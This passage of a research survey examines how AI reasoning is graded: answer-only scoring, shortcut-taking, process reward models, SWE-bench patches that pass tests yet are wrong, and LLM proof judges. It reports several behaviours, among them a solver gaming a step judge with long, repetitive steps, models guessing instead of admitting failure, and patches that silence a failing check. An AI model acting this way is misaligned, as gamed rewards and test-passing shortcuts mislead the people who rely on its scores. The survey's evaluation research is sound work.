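It was not always clear, however, whether a solution contained an error. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all of them, and GPT-5.5 was used to challenge those labels and to produce its own. On the solutions that both labeled, the physicists and Claude agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a first false step, they named the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance. In an earlier pilot with 18 solutions,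 six human annotators agreed with one another at similar rates. They discussed how to treat exploration more than any other issue.

The lead author settled disagreements over 42 solutions without knowing which side had proposed which label. These included 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step. He could see the answer key, which may have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss. The agreement figures don't cover the sorting into four groups, so the split between two serious errors and 22 harmless ones depends on the researchers' judgment.

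### Shortcuts in place of a derivation

In August 2026, Ren and colleagues looked for a broader kind of flaw, in which a model replaces the step the problem is meant to test with a search, a guess or a recalled formula, and never establishes the answer independently. For example, one model had to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038.

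Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam. Up to three models judged each solution without seeing the answer key, and none judged its own. The table shows six of the eleven solvers. Its last column gives g, calculated by treating right answers reached without a shortcut as valid.

| Solver | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut | Other attempts that reached the right answer (g) |
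|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 79% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 92% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 76% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 56% | 5% |

GPT-4.1, a much weaker model included for comparison, had the lowest g in the table and the lowest share of right answers without a shortcut. It took shortcuts in 60% of its solutions, but few of them led to the right answer. Those few still made up 44% of its right answers because it so rarely solved a problem without a shortcut. GPT-5.5 reached the right answer through a shortcut more than three times as often, but it also solved many more problems without one.

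The judges that produced these figures often made mistakes. On a sample of 300 solutions, each labeled by one expert, they caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Because the missed shortcuts outnumbered the false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. But with these error rates, that is true only when shortcuts are common enough, and about 35% of the sample involved them. In a set where only 10% of solutions involved shortcuts, the judges would flag 21%.

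The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary solutions, since the researchers deliberately included many suspicious ones in the sample. On easy problems, the judges flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. When Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier judge's results for how they had chosen the sample, its estimates rose in all three subjects. But those estimates cover right and wrong answers together, so the true rate for right answers by the strongest models could be higher or lower than the published one.

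A more basic problem is that a shortcut can still prove the answer. One question asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the question was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer. The reasoning is valid, even though it gives little evidence about the model's skill at number theory.

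To test whether models could do without shortcuts, the researchers also gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts that forbade or discouraged shortcuts and let the models decline to answer. With the strictest prompt, which asked the models to plan the derivation first, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of attempts that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Conditional validity, here the share of right answers reached without shortcuts, therefore rose from 84% to 94%, mostly because the models declined problems where they would otherwise have guessed.

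Without such an instruction, models rarely admit failure. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, they did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114. A model that always submits an answer has more chances to be right by luck.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Problems | What makes a solution invalid | Conditional validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlist | A significant error or an incomplete solution | 0–14% |
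| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Answer contests | An invalid proof | about 70% for o3, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Ren and colleagues | Competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | A shortcut at the step being tested | 56–92% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics from Humanity's Last Exam | Any false step | 84% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same | Failure of the supporting argument | 99% |

The strength of the solver explains part of the range, since a model that can solve most of the problems rarely depends on luck. Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts fell from 49.5% of all solutions with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

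However, a model's strength matters only relative to the difficulty of the problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, right answers came with invalid proofs more often on harder problems, and most often in geometry. *QEDBENCH* found that leading models' university-level proofs were nearly perfect when the problem had a standard procedure. In areas such as analysis, many proofs earned high marks but fell just short of the strict pass mark.

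How often wrong reasoning reaches the right answer also depends on the form of the answer. A whole number or the name of a compound is easier to search for and check than a formula. This may be why Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but in only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also very hard. A yes-or-no question is the extreme case, since a random guess is right half the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

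The choice of subject explains much of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies of shortcuts and errors. Both tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts behind 8% to 21% of these models' right answers, while Yeadon and colleagues found a failed argument behind only 1%. In the prompt experiment, which used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.5, shortcuts accounted for about 21% of right answers in mathematics and only 5% in physics.

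Faulty answer keys, like those Ansari and colleagues found in physics benchmarks, can also distort the measure. A sound solution that disagrees with a wrong key is left out of the count of right answers, while a flawed one that repeats the key's mistake is included. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions, judged the keys to 16 of them to be wrong or physically unsound, and used corrected keys for 14 of the 79 questions in their final set.

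The remaining difference is what each study counts as valid. An olympiad marker deducts points for a missing proof, and Ren and colleagues count a formula stated without derivation as a shortcut if the derivation was the point of the question. Yeadon and colleagues would accept the same formula if it was true, but they count a false remark in an abandoned attempt as an error, which an olympiad marker would probably ignore. If the eight errors in exploratory or corrected passages didn't count, conditional validity in their study would rise from 84% to 90%.

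Choice of method is another point of disagreement. At the 2025 USAMO, nine of the 44 solutions to the geometry problem were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations instead of geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues regretted the method but still counted the solutions as correct. People designing a benchmark to test geometric insight might reasonably give these solutions no credit, even though their reasoning contains no errors.

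## What are the risks of grading only the final answer?

If people need only the final answer, a correct answer reached by luck is as useful as any other correct answer. It does harm when people treat its grade as evidence about the reasoning, or when a model learns from that grade. The harm differs between the three main uses of a grade: scoring a benchmark, choosing among several solutions and rewarding a model in training.

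### Benchmark scores

On problems that need an argument, a final-answer score overstates a model's ability because it counts lucky answers as successes. The overstatement grows when a benchmark allows many attempts and needs only one of them to be right. If a model never reasons validly but has a chance g of a lucky answer on each attempt, its chance of at least one lucky answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ᴺ. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would answer about 64% of the problems correctly.

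Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B on final answers and then gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem. Its final-answer score kept rising with the number of attempts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning, the score was much lower and leveled off at around 64 attempts.

Lucky answers can also hide differences between models. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had come from flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 got 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27, Claude 4 Sonnet 26 and o4-mini 25. Excluding answers that rested on flawed reasoning reduced the counts to 25, 19, 15 and 13. The order stayed the same, but GPT-5's lead over o4-mini grew from 4 problems to 12. The effect would be smaller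 on an ordinary benchmark, because Mang and colleagues chose problems that are prone to lucky answers.

Grading only the final answer has also affected the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Judged only by final answers, a base model given enough attempts often solves as many problems as its trained version, so some researchers concluded that training only makes existing abilities easier to reach. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model and had a small DeepSeek model judge the reasoning as well. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model then scored lower than the trained one at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Training made less difference on two easier benchmarks.

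But luck probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which takes the other side, reports a manual check of hard questions that the base model had answered correctly. In one set, 24 of 25 questions had at least one valid solution among the attempts, and in another, 5 of 6 did.

### Choosing among solutions

Suppose six of a model's ten attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only two of those six contain a valid argument. A judge with the V1 mathematics prompt, which ignores rigor, should give all six the same rating once it is sure the answer is right. Choosing one of the six at random would then give a valid argument only a third of the time. This matters to a student who wants to learn the method, though not to someone who only needs the answer.

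Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, has the same weakness. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used it to choose among 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, picking at random among those with the most common answer. When the chosen answer was right, the solution still contained a wrong step 11.4% of the time. When a trained judge chose the solution instead, that error rate fell to 4.4%, and the share of wrong final answers fell from 22.3% to 14.8%.

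That judge was trained only on final answers, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with human verdicts on those steps 85% of the time, and with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. A judge trained on final answers can therefore still score sound reasoning higher, as long as nobody tells it to ignore rigor. The researchers warn that this may not hold in subjects where wrong steps often lead to right answers, as they rarely do in grade-school mathematics.

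### Rewarding answers or steps

In training, grading only the final result is called *outcome supervision*, and grading each step is called *process supervision*. In an early comparison of the two, Uesato and colleagues trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on complete solutions written by people. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first version's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The human annotators often disagreed about these errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

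In one example, a model trained on final answers had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12. This solution received the same reward as a sensible one.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to train a *process reward model*, a judge that scores individual steps. They used the judge to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. On 234 questions from recent exams, it chose a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

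The two judges were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller judges on identical solutions with different labels. The judges trained on labels for each step performed best. Those trained on the large step judge's single verdict on each solution came second. Those trained on a check of the final answer came last, partly because that check labels a solution as correct even when flawed reasoning led to the right answer. The researchers scored all these judges only by the final answers they chose, so step labels helped even when reasoning was not scored.

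Later work has tried to avoid the cost of human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step several times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This brings back some of the problem with grading only the final answer, since an unsound step can still lead to the right answer. LeanPRM instead takes its labels from steps checked in Lean.

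### Filtering solutions in Beyond Correctness

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to use a step judge in training without letting the solver exploit it. They describe a model's solution to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the other two. The 1- and 2-gram coins would be lighter even if every coin were genuine, so the conclusions the model drew from the weighing were baseless. Its final answer, that two weighings are enough, was still right and earned the full reward.

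As before, v is the share of attempts that are valid and g is the share of the rest that are lucky, so the average reward is v + (1 − v)g. A model can raise it by reasoning better or by getting lucky more often. Raising v by one percentage point adds 1 − g points, and raising g by one point adds 1 − v. In the earlier example of hard problems, where v is 5% and g is 15%, raising v by one point adds 0.85 points to the average reward, while raising g by one point adds 0.95.

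The standard method in these experiments, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem. It compares each solution's reward with the group average and makes the better ones more likely. Ye and colleagues keep the final answer as the reward but change which solutions the model learns from. The model writes extra solutions, for example 16 when it will learn from eight. Each solution's score is the average of the step judge's scores for its steps, with a penalty if it has only one step or far too many.

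The method then separates solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones and keeps as close to an equal number of each as possible. With 11 right and five wrong solutions, it would keep four of each. Among the right ones, it keeps those with the highest step scores. Among the wrong ones, one version chooses at random, while another drops solutions whose steps look mostly sound, so that training doesn't discourage good reasoning because of one late mistake. The two groups need separate rankings because wrong solutions often contain many correct steps. In a single ranking, the filter removed too many wrong solutions.

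Adding the average step score to the final-answer reward is simpler, but it lets a solver increase its reward by writing whatever the step judge scores highly. In the experiments, the solver wrote longer and longer solutions full of repetitive steps, which raised the average step score, and its solutions lost nearly all their variety. With the filter, a high step score does not increase the reward and only makes a solution more likely to be used. The solver still has some incentive to raise its step scores, but a weaker one.

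The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Final answer only | Two rewards added | Filter on right answers | Filter on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the rewards was worse than using the final answer alone for all three models, and much worse for Llama. Filtering only the right answers helped each time, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Filtering both right and wrong answers slightly hurt Llama, perhaps because the step judge was trained on solutions by Qwen models. The filter also worked with a much weaker step judge, and the larger Qwen model then reached 51.0% accuracy.

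The effect on reasoning is less impressive. Claude judged that, before training, 26.3% of the larger Qwen model's right answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. By these figures, the share of flawed solutions among the answers kept falls only from 26% to about 18%.

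Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers from the model trained on final answers alone and in 6% of those from the model trained with the filter. The figures before and after training may not cover the same problems, but they suggest that training on final answers alone removed most of the flawed reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also had a model continue from each step eight times, and continuations from the filtered model's steps reached the right answer more often. This is evidence that the steps are useful, but this test can't detect an error that leaves the final answer unchanged.

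Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, which a small judge model assigned using a rubric for each problem. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. "Miracle steps", where the right result appears without derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because solutions became longer and more detailed.

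Miracle steps may come partly from memorization. When the small model had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. If a model has memorized an answer, a final-answer reward encourages it to give that answer however poor its argument is.

### The case for grading only the answer

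An answer key takes little work to write. Uesato and colleagues needed at most four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem for the final answer, compared with hundreds for a full solution. The same key can also be used to grade every later attempt at the problem, while step labels apply only to the solution that someone labeled.

With an answer key, a solver also gains nothing by sounding confident or writing at length, because only the answer counts. A step judge is a trained model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that it brings back the opportunity for gaming that answer checking had removed. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scores can reward fluent but wrong solutions, and that they work best for comparing solutions whose final answers are equally right or wrong. The failure of the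 added rewards in Ye and colleagues' experiments is an example of this danger.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that final-answer rewards favor valid reasoning, even though they don't grade the reasoning itself. GRPO makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that score above the group average. If valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning, it scores above that average and invalid reasoning scores below it. In the earlier example, where 52 of 100 attempts reach the right answer, the average reward is 0.52. Attempts with valid reasoning receive 1, and the others average 0.20.

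They saw this in practice when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on final answers. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first training steps, on both easy and hard questions. This fits the drop in flawed reasoning that Ye and colleagues found with the same kind of reward.

The argument is weaker on hard problems. In the example with only 5% valid attempts, the average reward is about 0.19 overall and 0.15 for invalid attempts, so training barely discourages them.

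Invalid reasoning also includes many habits with different success rates, which the argument treats as one habit with one rate. GRPO strengthens any habit that succeeds more often than average. If guessing from small cases gives the right answer 60% of the time and the average reward is 0.52, the model will guess this way more often, even if invalid reasoning as a whole becomes rarer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a bias that happens to give right answers.

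Finally, grading only the final answer gives no training signal once every answer in a group is right, because no solution then scores above or below the group's average. In Wen and colleagues' training run, nearly all answers to the easy questions were eventually right, but a substantial share of the solutions still had flaws in their reasoning that a final-answer reward can't remove.

Grading only the final answer is the better choice when the answer key is reliable and wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, especially if the only model available to judge the steps is weak. It is a poor choice when answers are easy to guess or remember, or when people will rely on the reasoning. It isn't possible for proofs, which is why DeepSeek trained a judge of whole proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), along with a second check to catch cases where the judge reported errors that weren't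 in the proof.

### Programs that pass their tests

Grading code only by whether it passes tests is like grading mathematics only by the final answer. But a program that passes every test can still fail on other inputs, whereas a correct final answer is correct however the model found it. A test-only grade can therefore be wrong about whether the program works, as well as about the reasoning behind it.

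Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined this risk in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. A model proposes a *patch*, a set of edits meant to fix the problem. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass.

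Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on the accepted patches from three systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The systems' scores fell from 62.2% to 57.0%, from 60.2% to 55.6% and from 53.0% to 49.2%, but their order did not change.

They then had a language model write new tests to find inputs on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the developers' patch, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. Different behavior isn't always wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be right, and couldn't settle the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, and that accepting them raises the systems' scores by about six percentage points. The true figure could be higher, since they counted only the certain errors.

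One of the wrong patches resembles a right answer with a wrong argument. When a certain setting was off, a mathematics library rejected ordinary points because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the model's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. This stopped the false rejections but also let the library accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point.

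In March 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, applied a stricter standard by asking whether the people who maintain a project's code would accept the patches. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

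Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about details isn't the main explanation.

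METR's figure is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 11% largely because it includes code that works but is poor. Neither figure necessarily applies to the models of late 2026, since the newest model METR tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. METR's models also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas a human contributor could. METR therefore concludes only that a benchmark score overstates how useful the models' first attempts are, not that models can't write acceptable patches.

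Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check their own change, and a different valid solution may fail them. This seems to be less common on SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review some of the patches that failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one of 27 problems.

### Grading the plan apart from the program

When a program fails its tests, the result doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong method or made a mistake in the code. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separate the two by asking the model for a plan in plain language before it writes the program. They used 83 contest problems with complete official tests and *editorials*, the organizers' explanations of how to solve each problem.

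Nineteen models solved an average of 23.2% of the problems when they wrote the program directly, 23.1% when they wrote their own plan first, and 37.7% when they were given the official editorial. GPT-5, the best model, went from 67.5% to 68.7% and then 83.1%. Many failures therefore came from the lack of a good plan, but even with the editorial's correct plan, the models often couldn't write a program that was correct and fast enough.

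An expert who had competed in the world finals of university programming graded 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Of the 15 sound plans, 12 led to programs that passed the full official tests, two to programs that were too slow, and one to a program that crashed. None of the seven unsound plans in this small sample led to a program that passed. A reward based only on the tests would have treated the three sound plans whose programs failed the same as the seven unsound ones.

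Expert grading of this kind takes hours, so Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade the plans against the official editorial. It agreed with the expert on whether a plan was sound in 18 of the 22 cases, a kappa of 0.61. A grader that passed every plan would have agreed in 15. Gemini gave the same reason as the expert for five of the seven plans the expert considered unsound, but the same severity for only three.

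The researchers then used Gemini to grade the plans of all the models. Programs based on plans it graded as sound usually passed, and those based on plans it graded as wrong mostly gave wrong output. Plans graded as correct but too slow led to many more programs that exceeded the time limit. These patterns suggest that the grades are informative about the plans, although their agreement with human judgment was checked with only one expert on one contest.

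## How closely do language models match experts in grading proofs?

A language model's pass or fail verdict on an olympiad proof matches an expert's about 85% of the time when the model has a reference solution. Models are much less reliable on university and research mathematics, mainly because they accept flawed proofs.

Proofs are the natural test of whether a model can grade reasoning. Many have no final answer to check, and one gap can invalidate the whole argument even if the other steps are sound.

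### Marks for models and marks for single proofs

The 1,000 expert marks that Luong and colleagues released form a test set called IMO-GradingBench. Each item has one of 30 olympiad-level problems, a model's solution and an expert's mark from 0 to 7. The researchers gave models only the problem and the solution, and asked them to sort each solution into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 matched the expert's category most often, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.3%. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

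The same paper describes a proof judge, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results look far better. It marked 840 solutions, one from each of 14 models on each of 60 problems. Luong and colleagues averaged the judge's marks for each model and compared them with the experts' averages. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

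This judge had more help, since its prompt included a reference solution and a marking scheme. But averaging also hides a lot of error. Suppose that the judge's marks for single proofs have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7. Over 30 proofs these errors partly cancel, and the error in the average shrinks by a factor of √30, to about 0.37 points, or 5.2% of full marks. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the harder problems ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. The expected correlation is then

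16.5 / √(16.5² + 5.2²) ≈ 0.95

A judge that is often off by two points on individual proofs could therefore produce the paper's correlations. The two strongest models account for much of the spread in scores. The other twelve scored below 25%, and among them the same errors would give a correlation of only about 0.83. On 170 internal Google systems, the measured correlation was 0.87. The correlation also doesn't reflect this judge's tendency to mark too high.

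In one example, the solver had to show that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The solution combined this condition with the inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4) and concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because the two inequalities only show that both quantities are at most 2(x + y + z + t). For x = 20 and y = z = t = 1, the condition holds, but 8(xyzt)^(1/4) is about 17 and xyzt is 20. The expert gave the solution 0 points, while the judge accepted the step.

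The judge graded a geometry proof too harshly, giving it 0 points where the expert gave 6. The proof took an unexpected route and its main lemma left out a condition, but the lemma is easy to prove once that condition is restored. Luong and colleagues recommend using the judge alongside human marking when the grade of an individual proof matters.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested whether cheap open-weight models could grade proofs as well as expensive ones. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and the solution to be graded, but not the marking scheme. It could give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 or more was a pass. The table shows the results on a random sample of 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, with Gemini at its default setting.

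| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Kappa | Rank correlation with experts' marks | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.673 | 0.654 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
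| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
| Failing everything | 71.5% | 0 | undefined | $0 |

A judge that failed every solution would agree with the experts 71.5% of the time, so the best judges removed a little over half of the remaining disagreement. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Its two-point lead over Opus could be chance, and the table shows the best of its four runs. The four averaged 85.1%, and even using that average, GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to be five or more points worse than Opus. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the majority vote are also unlikely to be that much worse. Gemma was measurably worse than both expensive judges.

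The expensive judges ranked the solutions slightly better, which matters if marks are meant to measure quality as well as pass or fail. Grayzel ran them only once, on the 200 solutions. Their advantage may be due to chance in that small sample, because the cheap judges' rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 solutions.

More reasoning didn't always improve agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them equally often when it wrote about four times as much reasoning, at four times the cost. But on another sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at the lowest reasoning setting to 84% at the highest.

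### Majority and unanimous panels

Grayzel chose the three cheap judges partly because their biases differed. Gemma's marks were about half a point too high on average, DeepSeek's were about 0.8 points too low, and GPT-OSS's were close to the experts'. On the sample of 200, a majority vote of the three did slightly worse than GPT-OSS alone and cost about five times as much, even though voting should let such errors cancel.

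Grayzel then had the cheap judges grade all 1,000 solutions and tried a stricter rule, under which a solution passes only if all three judges pass it. To see whether the results held on other data, Grayzel repeated the experiment on ProofBench, the 435 expert-marked proofs released with *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*.

| Judge or panel | IMO-GradingBench: precision | IMO-GradingBench: recall | IMO-GradingBench: kappa | ProofBench: precision | ProofBench: recall | ProofBench: kappa |
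|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.717 | 0.781 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.716 | 0.889 | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.862 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.741 | 0.851 | 0.730 |
| Majority | 0.744 | 0.912 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.746 |
| Unanimous | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.725 | 0.887 | 0.585 | 0.644 |

On IMO-GradingBench, the majority panel wrongly passed 107 solutions and wrongly failed 30, while the stricter unanimous panel wrongly passed 45 and wrongly failed 76. Overall agreement with the experts was 87.9% for the unanimous panel and 86.3% for the majority panel. On ProofBench, the unanimous rule also raised precision by about ten points, but it failed 39 of the 94 correct proofs.

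The rankings were much less stable than this trade-off. GPT-OSS was the best single judge on the sample of 200, DeepSeek on the full 1,000 and Gemma on ProofBench. Grayzel also predicted that the unanimous panel would win on 600 solutions not used in the earlier analysis, but it only tied with the majority, at 87.3%. A unanimous panel is therefore better suited to uses such as training rewards, where accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

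About one in seven of the solutions that the panel passed unanimously still failed by the experts' marks. The experts had given 32 of these 45 solutions partial credit, with a mark of 4 or 5. The judges couldn't give those marks and had to choose between a 1 and a 6. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the solutions on which the panel and the experts disagreed, without showing it either verdict. Its verdict matched the experts' on 22 and the panel's on 18. Its explanations often depended on a judgment about standards, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

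### Judging without a reference solution

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had asked a similar question in April, but gave the models only the problem and the proof. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models on three sets of olympiad proofs, including IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. On those two sets, they counted a proof as correct only if it had received the full 7 points. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

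Nearly all of the gap between small and large models came from small models accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 percentage points more often than large models, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Small models were also less consistent. When each model graded every proof three times, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25 points lower for small models than for large ones.

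Prompt wording mattered even for the strongest judges. A prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because the model began to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge grading step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem earlier on.

They also looked at how GPT-OSS-120B came to accept flawed proofs. In one case, it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and judged it correct. In another, the proof omitted some cases, and the model supplied the missing argument itself and then passed the proof. One of their remedies uses this tendency: the judge is told to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial.

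Another AI model searched for prompts to expose such errors and found a set of twelve. At least one of the twelve led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, so the small model can recognize most of these errors with the right prompt. Each prompt was too strict to use alone, and some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a less strict panel, which calls the same model twelve times with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On ProofBench, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as the large models.

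Small judges trailed by up to 11 points without a reference solution, but Grayzel found two cheap judges that didn't trail at all when given one. Grayzel's explanation is that a reference leaves the judge less to work out for itself. This fits the results for final answers, where a correct reference helped judges most on questions they couldn't answer. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Grayzel didn't test Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest judge in Naik and colleagues' test, and accepted 6 points as a pass.

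### University and research mathematics

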